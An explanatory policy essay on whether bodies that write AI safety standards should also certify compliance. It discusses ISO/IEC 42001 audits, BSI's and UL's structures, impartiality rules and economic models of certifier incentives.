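# Should bodies that write AI safety standards also certify compliance with them?

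## Who writes a standard, who checks compliance and who checks the checkers

A safety standard sets out requirements that someone can check a product, system or organisation against. Engineers have written standards for boilers and electrical goods for generations. In the past few years standards bodies have begun writing them for artificial intelligence, covering how a developer should assess risks, who in the company is responsible for them and what records it must keep. Certification is a further step, in which a certifier examines a particular company or product, decides whether it meets the requirements and puts the decision in writing. Customers and governments that cannot inspect an AI company themselves can then rely on the certificate.

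In some industries one organisation both writes the requirements and issues the certificates, while in others two unconnected organisations do these jobs. AI has no settled practice yet. The argument over which arrangement suits AI is hard to follow without knowing who does what, because certification usually involves more than two organisations.

### The separate jobs

A *standard-setter* writes the standard and decides when to change it. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which works on information technology with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are non-governmental bodies in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, which take part in the technical committees that draft the standards.

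Besides a standard, a certification programme needs rules that set out what it covers, which requirements apply and what method assessors use. ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary of the field, calls this set of rules a scheme and the body that sets them the *scheme owner* (ISO, 2020). The scheme owner may be the standard-setter, the certifier, a trade association or a government.

Someone then gathers evidence. A laboratory test determines a characteristic of a product. An audit examines an organisation through interviews, observation of its work and a review of its records. Both are forms of *conformity assessment*, which ISO defines as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", adding that the result can be negative. The *certifier* weighs the evidence, decides whether the requirements are met and, if they are, issues the certificate. Often one firm both conducts the audit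 and makes the decision, using different people for each.

*Accreditation*, the check on the checkers, is a formal finding that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. Most countries have a national body that grants it. That body's authority can come from government or, in ISO's vocabulary, from contracts, market acceptance or scheme owners.

Regulators and courts can fine a company or order a product off the market, but none of these bodies can. Where a law calls for conformity assessment, a public authority also decides how much to rely on these bodies. In the United States, each agency decides for each regulation whether to ask for first-, second- or third-party assessment, according to StandardsPortal's *Key organizations*. In the European Union, member states designate certifiers, known as notified bodies, to carry out some assessments under product law.

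The three kinds of assessment differ in who does them. In a *first-party* assessment, the maker checks its own product. An assessment is still first-party if an outsider does it on the maker's behalf and under its control; ISO's example is a consultant who carries out a company's internal audits. A *second-party* assessor, such as a buyer, has an interest in the product as a user. ISO also puts consumer groups and regulators who apply consumer-protection law in this category. A *third-party* assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in what it assesses. Only a third party can certify or accredit, as a table in StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* shows. A manufacturer may test its own product and declare that it conforms, but the declaration is not a certificate.

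ISO's definition of a third party requires independence from the maker and the user of a product, but not from whoever wrote the requirements. A body that drafts a standard and then certifies a product it neither makes nor uses is therefore a third party in ISO's sense. The term "independent third-party certification" can apply whether or not the certifier also wrote the standard.

ISO also tries to keep the choice of assessor out of the standards themselves. The final draft of ISO/IEC 17007 (ISO, 2025), guidance for people who write requirements, lists neutrality about who performs the assessment as one of its five principles. A well-drafted requirement should work equally well whether a maker, a buyer or an independent body does the assessment.

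### One certificate, followed through the chain

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001 (Anthropic, 2025). Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM are certified to the same standard, according to Anda Bologa's 2026 overview for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers the *AI management system*, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern how it develops or uses AI. A company that follows the standard assigns responsibility, assesses risks, documents decisions, monitors performance and responds when something goes wrong.

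ISO did not issue Anthropic's certificate. It states on its certification page that "ISO does not perform certification or issue certificates", and it lets nobody use its logo in connection with certification. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* makes clear that it does not accredit certifiers either. In a joint statement on ISO 9001, the quality management standard, ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, until recently the world association of accreditation bodies) add that ISO does not control the certifiers. Anyone who doubts a certificate must first complain to the body that issued it. If that fails, ISO offers to help the parties talk but guarantees no result.

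Anthropic's certifier was Schellman Compliance, a private firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. Firms like Schellman work under two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all kinds of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. Anthropic received its certificate six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the first audit cannot have followed the published text.

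The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies, sets out clause by clause what a certifier now has to show. Much of it concerns competence. Each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level and four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, with at least one year related to AI systems. Each also needs 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems, either ten audit days or three full audits. One year with AI systems is little experience for someone auditing a frontier developer, though the team as a whole must be competent across everything the certificate covers. To allow for a shortage of experienced people, the committee lets an audit leader count three audits of information-security systems in place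 of three AI ones for up to two years after the year of publication.

Other clauses limit the certifier's ties to its client. It may not advise a client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may point out where a company could improve but may not recommend a specific solution. It may not outsource the work. The people who audit a client may not decide whether to certify it. If a client wants to withhold source code, raw data or other sensitive records, the certifier must judge whether it can audit properly without them. If it cannot, the audit does not go ahead until the client grants access.

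A certificate normally runs for three years. In the first stage of the initial audit, the auditors study the design of the management system; in the second, they check whether the company operates it as designed. Shorter surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a full recertification audit in the third. Amazon Web Services, for instance, obtained its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

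ISO takes no part in any single certificate, but it writes both the requirements for companies and the requirements for the firms that certify them. Its subcommittee for AI standards also prepared ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that certify AI management systems, according to that document's foreword (ISO, 2025). A different ISO committee maintains the general rules for certifiers. Some ISO members are also certifiers themselves, including the British Standards Institution (BSI), the United Kingdom's member. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it had become the first body in the world to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three accreditation bodies, one American, one British and one Dutch.

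Global Accreditation Cooperation, an international organisation that has taken over the roles of the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories, oversees the accreditation bodies and is the last link in the chain. The chain can also end earlier, because accreditation is optional. Susanne Kuch and Raoul Kirmes, of Germany's accreditation body DAkkS, write in *AI Certification* that only an accredited third party may certify. But ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves the choice to seek accreditation to the certifier, and ISO tells buyers that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. A company can thus hold a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 from a firm that no accreditation body has ever examined, though Anthropic's certificate came from a firm that one has examined.

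### What the certificate tells a buyer about a model

Auditors examine a company's management system and consider a model only as evidence of how well that system works. Under ISO/IEC 42006, they determine whether the system is effective, whether the company has identified the controls that its own risk assessment calls for, and whether it has achieved the objectives it set for the system. In the second stage, they also confirm that the company follows its own policies and procedures. The company therefore sets much of what it is audited against. Two developers that accept very different levels of risk could both pass, provided that each had a defensible risk assessment and acted on it.

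Under the rules for certifiers, every certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and a client may not let anyone think that its certifier has approved a product. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The audit report must include a disclaimer that the auditors worked from a sample. A certificate may also cover only part of a company's AI work. The AWS certificate of 2024, for example, covered four named services, one of them Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models.

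Anthropic describes its certificate as independent validation that it has "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks" from its systems. Such an audit can support that claim, but it does not show that the framework catches every serious risk or that a given version of Claude is safe to release. Bologa likewise says that the industry's certificates do not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias.

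A certificate for the model itself would be a product certificate, which certifiers issue under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. A management-system certificate can contribute to a product certificate and save some duplicate work. Kuch and Kirmes see a different obstacle, which is that the procedures for certifying AI products largely exist but the measurements do not. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model is "robust", and no agreed threshold for it to reach. Without an agreed measure, certifiers cannot reproduce each other's results. Kuch and Kirmes conclude that for complex models such as deep neural networks, certification of the management system is the only "trust anchor" available. Both work for an accreditation body, and "trust anchor" is a generous term for an indirect check that has become the main one because the direct one is missing. The lack of measurements also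 affects who should write AI standards, since the few people able to devise measurements may also be the people best able to apply them.

### The question, stated exactly

*Role separation* means that one body writes an AI safety standard and can change it, while a different body, the certifier, decides whether a particular developer or system meets it.

The relation between the certifier and the company it assesses gets far more attention in the rules. Money is the usual threat to the certifier's independence from that company, called *client independence*, because the company generally chooses its certifier and pays the fee. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades client independence in four steps. At the lowest step, a company reviews itself. At the second, the reviewer is another team in the same reporting line. At the third, the reviewer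 is a separate organisation that the company pays, and the paper places most of today's third-party audits of algorithms here. At the highest, somebody else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. An ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit is on the third step.

Almost all the safeguards in the NABCB checklist protect a certifier's independence from its clients. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists possible threats to a certifier's impartiality, including ownership, finances, shared staff, training and sales commissions. The list is open-ended, but it does not include writing the standard, and no clause in the checklist bars a certifier from applying requirements it wrote. ISO stays out of certification as a matter of its own policy. The rules for certifiers would not stop another standard-setter from certifying compliance with its own standard, and some private AI schemes, such as AIUC-1,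 bring the two roles much closer together.

A certification system can have role separation without client independence, or the reverse. Suppose a charity called the Harbour Institute writes a safety standard for chatbots and leaves certification to an unrelated audit firm. The firm earns most of its income from one chatbot developer, which can take its business elsewhere. The roles are completely separate, but the firm has little independence from its client. Now suppose the Institute certifies chatbots itself, with money from a public levy, and developers can neither choose their assessor nor withhold payment. The certifier no longer has any reason to please the developer, but it does have a reason to defend its own standard. If a chatbot that meets every requirement goes on to do harm, the Institute has to judge whether a certificate based on its own requirements was worth anything.

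## What it means to keep the two roles separate

An organisation that sells certificates for its own standard may write the standard to suit that business, for instance by favouring requirements that its own auditors are best placed to check. It may also certify unsafe products, because authors are slow to admit that a product can meet all their requirements and still be unsafe. People who call for separation want to prevent both problems, but they can mean anything from giving the two roles to different teams to passing a law that forbids one organisation from doing both.

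### Five degrees of separation

The weakest way to separate the roles is to assign them to different staff. A hypothetical Harbour Institute, for instance, could bar anyone who drafted a requirement from deciding whether a chatbot meets it. A drafter would then never have to defend her own clause while a certificate depended on it. But the same director would still set both teams' budgets and could warn the drafters that a stricter requirement would drive clients away.

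A *financial ring fence* adds separate accounts and rules on what money may pass between the two activities. If a government gives the Institute a grant to write standards, the fence stops the Institute from using that money to subsidise cheap audits and undercut other certifiers. Published accounts also show outsiders how much each activity earns. But one board still oversees both activities, and rules that keep grant money out of certification may still allow profits from certification to pay for standards.

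The Institute could also move certification into a *subsidiary*, a company that it owns. The subsidiary has its own directors, accounts and contracts, and clients can sue it for its own mistakes. An instruction to be lenient with a client has to pass from one company to the other, which makes it more likely to leave a record. But the Institute appoints the directors and collects the profit, so it still gains as much from a popular certificate as before.

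Under *separate ownership*, neither body holds shares in the other or appoints its directors, so the standard-setter cannot give the certifier orders or take a share of its profit. But contracts can restore much of the link between them. If the certifier pays the Institute a royalty on every certificate, the Institute again has a reason to write a standard that many chatbots can pass. Staff may also move between the two bodies, and the certifier's employees may sit on the committee that drafts the standard.

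At the strict end of the scale, a *legal ban* forbids one body to do both jobs. A board can merge two teams again or buy back a company it has sold, but it cannot repeal a law. The ban's effect depends on its wording. A law that only stops a body from certifying against its own standard would still allow royalties and committee seats. A large developer could also still dominate the drafting committee and then choose its own certifier. No degree of role separation solves that problem, which concerns capture of the committee and the certifier's independence from its client.

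The scale is rough. Two departments with strict rules separating them may share less money than a parent organisation and a subsidiary without such rules. Organisations also combine several of these arrangements.

### BSI's ring fence

According to BSI's public note on impartiality, its parent company is the United Kingdom's national standards body and, with its group companies, also sells certification, product testing and training. The parent company's royal charter permits these sales provided they do not prejudice its work on standards.

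A *Memorandum of Understanding* between the UK Government and BSI, signed on 16 September 2024 to replace one from 2002, turns that condition into more detailed commitments. Under its fifth article, "The ring fence", BSI may spend the government's annual contribution only on its work as national standards body and must keep that money entirely separate from the funding of its other activities.

Article 5.2 applies the separation to management as well as money. When BSI's managers make decisions about standards work, they must further the public interest and the interests of the people who use and help write standards. They may not favour BSI's commercial operations to the detriment of that work. They also may not favour a class of business that includes those operations, which would rule out, for example, steering a standard towards the needs of certifiers in general. Where the standards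 side works with BSI's commercial side for the benefit of standards users, BSI must offer outside firms similar opportunities, but only as far as competition law requires. This adds little, since BSI would have to obey competition law anyway.

BSI "must be able to demonstrate" that it keeps to all of this. The memorandum provides for accounts of how BSI spends public money and allows the government to have them audited. It sets up no comparable inspection of management decisions, which are much harder to check from outside. Accounts can show that a grant was spent on the wrong activity, but not that managers put off considering a proposal for a new standard.

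In Article 5.3, BSI undertakes that provisions in British Standards will not discriminate between conformity assessment bodies, so a requirement may not favour BSI's auditors over a rival's. For European and international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, BSI is one member among many and promises only "all reasonable efforts" to achieve this. The article does not cover early knowledge of revisions. An auditor who hears from a colleague how a standard is likely to change can prepare training and sales material before competitors do. BSI publishes drafts for comment, about 2,300 in 2025, which shortens that head start but does not remove it.

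Under Article 6.3, BSI will normally cover any losses it makes as national standards body with profit from its commercial businesses. The UK Government and BSI agreed to discuss public help, or a smaller programme of standards, only if the losses are severe or lasting, BSI has exhausted other reasonable remedies, and standards written for public-policy reasons have contributed significantly to the losses. If the market for standards shrinks for structural reasons, however, the national body cannot expect "large and continuing cross-subsidy" from the rest of the group. If keeping a commercial business would put the standards work at risk, BSI should sell the business.

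The financial separation therefore stops public money from funding certification, while certification income helps fund standards. BSI's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025* shows the size of the commercial side. Group revenue in 2025 was £748.9 million, divided as follows.

| Division | What it sells | Revenue, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Solutions | Standards, and advice on developing them | £85.6m | 11.4% |
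| Assurance Services | Management-system certification, supplier and internal audits, training | £313.9m | 41.9% |
| Regulatory Services | Product certification and testing, including medical devices | £287.4m | 38.4% |
| Consulting Services | Advice on safety, the environment and supply chains | £62.0m | 8.3% |

The two middle divisions earned about seven times as much as the division that develops and sells standards. Certification's share was somewhat less than their combined 80%, because Assurance Services also includes training and supplier audits. Even so, anyone who runs the standards side knows that those two divisions would cover a loss.

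Pay also ties the two roles together. Scott Steedman, BSI's Director-General for standards, signed the memorandum for BSI and sits on its board. Group profit and group revenue carried 65% of the weight in his annual bonus for 2025, and carry 70% for 2026. His 2025 bonus was £172,521, a little over half of it for those two measures. Internal projects, such as a new customer-management system, carried another 15% of the weight, and personal objectives set by the chief executive carried the last 20%. The personal objectives may well concern standards, but none of the group-wide targets did. A senior manager whose bonus depends mainly on group results has a reason to care how a decision about standards affects certification. Under Article 5.2, he must disregard that effect when considering it would harm the standards work.

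This does not show that BSI has ever changed a standard to suit its certification business. More than 12,600 committee members, most of them sent by industry, government, universities or consumer groups, work on the texts, and BSI's managers do not dictate clauses to them. The managers influence which projects start, how much staff time each one gets and how quickly it moves. Although the memorandum is not legally binding, BSI has a strong reason to comply with it. Either side can end it on a year's notice, and BSI lists a breach among its principal risks because the group could lose its national appointment. The board's audit committee reviewed compliance with the financial obligations in June 2025. A committee of independent members from industry, government and society advises the board on standards policy, but the same board is responsible for both standards and certification.

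BSI already works on both standards and certification for AI. In 2025 its standards staff helped develop a European quality-management standard linked to the EU AI Act, while its certifiers sold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. That year its Regulatory Services division also reported strong growth, from a small base, in AI-related work.

All of these safeguards protect the standard from the certification business. The memorandum covers BSI's commercial activities only where they may harm its work as national standards body. It has no clause on influence in the opposite direction, which might make an auditor hesitate to say that a BSI standard is inadequate. On the scale of separation, BSI combines a ring fence with group companies, some of which have their own statutory authority to certify. The ring fence is unusually explicit for an arrangement inside one group, but its strength depends on BSI's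 managers and on a government willing to use its right to leave.

### UL's separate bodies and their common ownership

UL began as one organisation and has since split into three. For more than a century, the non-profit now called UL Research Institutes carried out safety research, wrote standards and tested products against them. It moved testing and certification into a company, now called UL Solutions, in 2012 and its standards work into another non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, in 2021, according to a filing by UL Solutions. The company took its current name in 2022 and listed its shares in New York in 2024.

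UL Standards & Engagement, which writes UL standards, controls UL Solutions, which certifies products, although the two are separate on paper. UL Solutions' *Proxy Statement* of April 2026, which tells shareholders what they will vote on, describes the ownership ties. UL Standards & Engagement holds 94.1% of the votes in UL Solutions. Its shares carry ten votes each and make up about 62% of all the shares, so it also has the largest interest in the company's profits. The original parent, UL Research Institutes, is the sole member of UL Standards & Engagement, which is roughly like being the sole owner of an organisation that has no shares.

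UL Standards & Engagement names four of UL Solutions' twelve directors, including the chair, and its votes can decide any board election. UL Solutions needs written consent from UL Standards & Engagement to appoint a new chief executive, enter a major new line of business outside its usual fields, merge with another company or depart from its dividend policy.

Money and services pass between the two in smaller amounts. In 2025 UL Solutions paid $22 million, less than 1% of its nearly $3.1 billion in revenue, for access to the library of standards for itself and its certification customers. It earned $2 million for providing the two non-profits with personnel, finance, IT and legal services. It also rents office space in North Carolina to UL Standards & Engagement, and employees of the non-profits take part in some of UL Solutions' benefit plans.

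The shared name may matter more than any of these payments. UL Solutions owns the trademarks, including the UL Mark, and licenses them to the standards body free of charge. The standards body may sublicense them, but not to competitors of UL Solutions. If a certified product caught fire, the standards body's reputation would suffer too, and a public admission that a UL standard was weak would hurt the certifier. Both organisations therefore have an interest in protecting the name, even though they have separate boards.

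Some safeguards exist, but they serve investors by helping to stop a controlling owner from taking value from the other shareholders. Directors whom UL Standards & Engagement did not name meet regularly without the directors it named, and the audit committee has to review material dealings with the major shareholder. Article 5.3 commits BSI to treat rival certifiers equally, but none of the agreements that UL Solutions describes commits UL Standards & Engagement to do the same. Such a duty may exist elsewhere, for instance in its procedures for consulting on draft standards.

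In substance, UL Solutions is therefore a subsidiary with outside shareholders, but UL is easy to misplace on the scale because its legal form suggests separate ownership. Having outside shareholders subjects UL Solutions to disclosure duties, which have put its ties to the standards body on public record in more detail than most private groups offer. Those shareholders also want certification to grow. Some of the ties may weaken. The standards body's right to name four directors ends on 16 April 2031, or earlier if it sells enough of its shares. After that it may still name two if it holds at least 20% of the votes, and it keeps its consent rights for as long as it holds at least 25%.

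A useful test of role separation has to cover who appoints the people in charge of each body and who gains when the certifier sells more, as well as whether different bodies write the standards and certify compliance. A test based only on whether the two bodies are separate organizations would pass UL and fail BSI, which gives too much weight to legal form.

### What the rules for certifiers forbid

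International rules on impartiality, which may bear on how far apart the two roles must be, come from the ISO/IEC 17000 series. The series includes ISO/IEC 17065 for product certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems and ISO/IEC 17011 for accreditation bodies.

ISO/IEC 17065 forbids product certifiers to advise their clients, a restriction that also applies to certifiers of management systems. It also forbids them to design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products they certify. Both prohibitions cover every part of the same legal entity and any organisation the certifier controls, so a certifier cannot avoid them by having a subsidiary give the advice. A related but separate company may give the advice, but the certifier's managers and the people who review evidence and decide on certificates may not take part in that company's work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 goes further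 by forbidding certifiers to offer management system consultancy to anyone, client or not.

These clauses are all meant to stop a certifier from judging work it helped to produce. An auditor who designed a company's risk process has a stake in finding that the process works. Neither ISO/IEC 17065 nor ISO/IEC 17021-1 has a similar rule against certifying compliance with a standard the certifier wrote. A note in ISO/IEC 17065 even lists the certifier among the possible owners of a certification scheme.

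A certifier decides whether a product meets a requirement, and does not have to decide whether the requirement was a good one. If a standard says that a cable must withstand a certain voltage, the body that wrote it can test the cable as fairly as anyone else, and has no stake in whether that particular cable passes. This distinction weakens when a requirement uses vague words, and AI standards contain many of them. To decide whether a chatbot is "robust", for example, the certifier has to settle what the word means, and if it also wrote the standard, it is partly judging the quality of its own drafting.

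The list of threats to impartiality is open-ended, so an accreditation body could treat writing the standard as one of them and ask a certifier how it deals with the conflict. But the accreditation body is not required to object.

Accreditation bodies face much stricter rules. ISO/IEC 17011 bars them from consultancy and from certifying, testing or inspecting in the fields they accredit. The EU has a similar rule in law, a ban of the strictest kind on the scale. Regulation 765/2008 forbids a national accreditation body to provide any service that certifiers provide, or to own shares in a certifier.

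The ban prevents an accreditation body from competing with the firms whose competence it judges. A standard-setter that certifies is in a comparable position, because it competes with other certifiers that depend on its text and on its answers to questions about that text. It has less power over them, since it cannot withdraw their accreditation. That difference may justify a lighter rule, but it hardly explains why the certification standards have no rule on standard-setters that certify. Laws on certification tend to lack one too. Article 31 of the EU AI Act, for instance, bars notified bodies from taking part in the design or sale of the systems they assess, but not from sitting on standards committees.

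### The neutrality principle

The international system does regulate the text of a standard, through the *neutrality principle* that first, second and third parties must all be able to assess compliance with it. ISO/IEC (1994) already set out this principle in guidance for standards writers.

*European Standards and conformity assessment*, guidance from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), requires a standard to contain all the information an assessor needs to check a product, but does not allow it to specify who does the checking. If a committee wants an independent body to do the checking, it must put that rule in a separate document, and the product requirements must work without it. For chatbots, one document might require a model to refuse a stated share of dangerous requests in a described test, and a second might require an outside laboratory to run the test. A government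 or a buyer could then adopt the first without the second. The current edition of the international guidance, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), makes separating these types of provision its first principle.

BSI's Article 5.3 does not mention that a standard could treat all certifiers equally and still create work for all of them by requiring certification where a manufacturer's own test would be enough. Neutral drafting prevents this, at least in the standard itself. CEN makes an exception when an EU mandate calls for assessment rules in a standard, as has happened with factory production control for construction products. It also acknowledges that several published standards included assessment rules by mistake, mainly because committees had not understood the policy, and it has told all committees to look for such rules and begin revisions.

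The principle does not limit who may help draft a standard. The 1994 guidance asked national members to include people with experience of conformity assessment in their delegations, because a requirement that nobody knows how to check is of little use. Many people with that experience work for certifiers. A standard's wording can therefore be neutral even if certifiers helped write it, and a certifier that took part will understand the reasons behind each clause better than one that only bought the document.

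AI may make the principle itself hard to maintain. If a standard has to contain everything an assessor needs, a standard for chatbots may have to include the test questions. Developers can then train a model to answer those questions, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. A trusted body could keep the questions secret and run the test itself. But developers and buyers could then no longer check for themselves whether a model meets the requirement, and the trusted body would decide both what the standard demands in practice and which models meet it.

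## The case for separation, premise by premise

The usual argument for role separation concerns a body that both writes a safety standard and sells certificates for it. It has four premises:

1. A certifier that earns fees gains from a standard that more clients can pass.
2. It gains from requirements that only its own tests satisfy.
3. It is slow to admit that its standard is flawed, because the admission devalues certificates it has already sold.
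4. A developer can capture one body with both powers more cheaply than two bodies with one power each.

The argument concludes from these premises that a body other than the certifier should write the standard. That follows only if the change would remove the pressure on the standard, and some of the premises describe pressure that would remain.

### More clients from a laxer standard

In a hypothetical market, ten AI developers would have to spend different amounts to meet a standard. The most careful one already does most of what the standard requires, so it would spend $1 million a year. The next would spend $2 million, and so on up to $10 million. A certificate is worth $6 million a year to any of them in extra sales, and the certifier charges $1 million a year for it. A developer with compliance costs of $5 million therefore breaks even. If developers that break even also apply, five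 get certified and the certifier collects $5 million a year in fees.

Now the certifier, which also writes the standard, relaxes it enough to halve every developer's compliance costs. These costs then range from 0.5 to 5, so all ten developers get certified and fee income doubles to 10. Rules that keep auditors honest about their clients would not prevent this, because every developer meets the relaxed standard.

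But buyers may notice that the standard is looser. If they then value the certificate at 3, a developer that pays the fee can afford to spend at most 2 on compliance. Four developers certify, and the certifier earns less than it did under the strict standard.

| Standard | Value of a certificate | Developers that certify | Certifier's fee income | Developers' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
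| Strict | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lax, buyers unaware | 6 | 10 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Lax, buyers aware | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The last column shows what the developers have left, in total, after paying for compliance and the certificate.

Laxity costs the certifier money only if the certificate's value falls below 3.5, a drop of more than two fifths. If buyers take a year to notice, the certifier earns an extra 5 in that year and then 1 less in every later year, so it would take five years of weaker sales just to cancel the gain. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may not look that far ahead.

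Fees probably influence certifiers. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) reports that credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate have consistently produced biased ratings, and that disclosing such a conflict can make the bias worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for independent audits of the leading AI companies, recommends that an auditor's fee never depend on its findings, but warns that the auditor may still expect future work to depend on them. By a common benchmark used elsewhere, a client threatens an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Each of the five clients in the example supplies 20%, and real auditors could easily be in the same position because there are so few frontier developers.

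But this kind of pressure affects any certifier that its clients choose and pay, whoever wrote the standard. In a trial in Gujarat, India, auditors hired by factories under-reported pollution, even though the government had set the limits. Premise 1 adds that a certifier that writes the standard can also please clients by relaxing a requirement and then auditing honestly against it.

### Whether reputation keeps a certifier strict

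One objection to premise 1 is that a certifier sells trust, so a lax standard would ruin its business. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) examines how far this is true. In the model, a sponsor, such as a company with a new technology, chooses among certifiers that range from friendly to tough. The certifier studies the technology and decides whether to endorse it, and may demand concessions to users, such as a lower price. Users then decide whether to adopt the technology. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse it, but its endorsement persuades more users.

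Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a compact version. A user's benefit is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the known strength of the proposal, *b* is hidden quality that only the certifier discovers, and *c* is the value of the concessions. The certifier endorses the proposal if

*a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* ≥ 0,

where *π* is the sponsor's profit and *α* is the weight the certifier gives it. A certifier with an *α* of zero cares only about users. Users cannot see *b*, but they know how friendly the certifier is. They can therefore work out how low *b* might be in an endorsed product and what it is on average. They adopt if that average is good enough. The sponsor's best choice is the friendliest certifier that users will still believe.

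As an invented example, suppose there are no concessions, *b* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and *a* is −2. Users will adopt only if endorsed products have an average *b* of at least 2. A certifier that rejects everything below −6 just meets that threshold, since the midpoint between −6 and 10 is 2. The sponsor chooses this certifier, which endorses 80% of products. A certifier that cared only about users would reject everything below 2 and endorse 40%. Half of the products that the chosen certifier endorses therefore leave their users worse off, but users still adopt endorsed products because the good ones make up for the bad ones. If the proposal is weaker, with *a* at −4, the average has to reach 4, so the sponsor needs a stricter certifier that rejects everything below −2.

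Reputation therefore gives a certifier some reason to be strict, because no sponsor pays for an endorsement that nobody believes. But the certifier needs to be only strict enough that its endorsements still sell. That may be tolerable for a video format, though it is a poor guarantee of safety, because one bad product may cause irreversible harm, and the good average quality of certified products does not help the people it injures.

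Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation of attractive standards makes society worse off. They do not conclude that governments should intervene. These results depend on users caring about the quality that the certifier checks. But much of the harm an AI safety standard is meant to prevent would fall on people who never bought the product, for example if a chatbot helped someone make a weapon. Buyers have little commercial reason to value a certificate less for ignoring that risk, so the outcome in the last row of the table might never occur.

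Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 standard-setting bodies. As it predicts, bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and sponsors of more mature technologies chose friendlier bodies. The concessions concerned patent licensing, so this is indirect evidence about safety. The link between friendliness and concessions was weaker in fields with few standard-setting bodies. Their explanation is that a sponsor with few alternatives has to accept whatever terms a body sets, so even a friendly body can ask for a lot. AI safety has few established standard-setting bodies, so a developer may not yet have much choice.

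A certifier may also prefer to be somewhat inaccurate. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Lévy, 2013) models a certifier that charges every applicant the same fee in advance, whether or not the applicant passes. Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier, but sellers of bad ones apply only if they have a fair chance of passing. A certifier known for rejecting nearly all bad products loses those sellers' fees, so its profit is highest when its reputation for accuracy is middling. If its reputation rises above that level, it has a reason to make its checks less precise.

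Competition helps in this model if each seller can use only one certifier. Sellers of good products go to the more accurate one, and sellers of bad products have to follow, because a certificate that no good product carries is worthless. If sellers can hold several certificates and the second is cheap, they apply to both certifiers, and each certifier then prefers an even lower reputation for accuracy than a monopolist would. AI developers are free to get several certificates, so having many certifiers would not necessarily make certification strict.

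Buyers also need a way to notice when a standard has slipped. A high pass rate would be one sign, but certifiers often keep failures private. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, attribute this partly to sellers, who want to avoid the stigma of rejection and may apply to an easier certifier after being rejected. The reputation objection would be stronger if certifiers had to publish how many applicants fail.

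### When the developers fund a separate standard-setter

Suppose an unrelated non-profit takes over the standard for the ten developers, and the certifier only applies it. The non-profit earns nothing from certificates and is funded by membership dues from the same ten companies.

The non-profit has no fees to gain from a laxer standard, but its members benefit from one. Before buyers notice, a laxer standard raises the developers' combined gain from 10 to 22.5. That increase of 12.5 compares with only 5 for the certifier when it wrote the standard itself. Nine of the ten developers gain something and the tenth breaks even. Under the strict standard, five developers cannot profitably certify, and if they stopped paying for it, the non-profit would lose half its dues.

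The risk of a buyer backlash restrains these members less than it restrained the certifier. If buyers find out and the certificate's value falls to 3, the four most careful developers lose money compared with the strict standard. The other six lose nothing, because they were earning nothing from certification before. Those six hold a majority on a committee with one vote per member, and five of them stand to gain from a laxer standard. In this example, the separate standard-setter could well end up laxer than the certifier would have been, because the certifier loses fees when the certificate loses its value.

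Separation relieves the pressure described in premise 1 only if the new standard-setter's income does not depend on how many developers can meet the standard. Membership dues depend on that number if members can leave. Income from selling copies of the standard does too, because more companies buy copies when more adopt it. A government grant does not, and neither does a levy that every developer must pay whether or not it is certified.

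### Requirements that only one certifier can test

The certifier in the example charges 1, perhaps because a rival would undercut a higher price. It can remove the rival by writing a standard that accepts only its own test. With the strict standard and a certificate worth 6, it then earns the most by charging 3. Three developers certify, and it earns 9, up from 5. The developers with compliance costs of 4 and 5 drop out, although they can meet the safety requirements as easily as before.

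Safe developers thus go without certificates, which is the reverse of the harm in premise 1. Both harms can also occur together. If buyers do not notice that the standard is laxer, six developers certify at a fee of 3 and the certifier earns 18, more than in any other case so far.

A vague word such as "robust" in a standard can favour its author's own tests without naming them, because a rival can never be sure that its test will count. The neutrality principle and BSI's promise about British Standards both discourage such wording, but a private scheme owner has no such obligation unless it accepts one.

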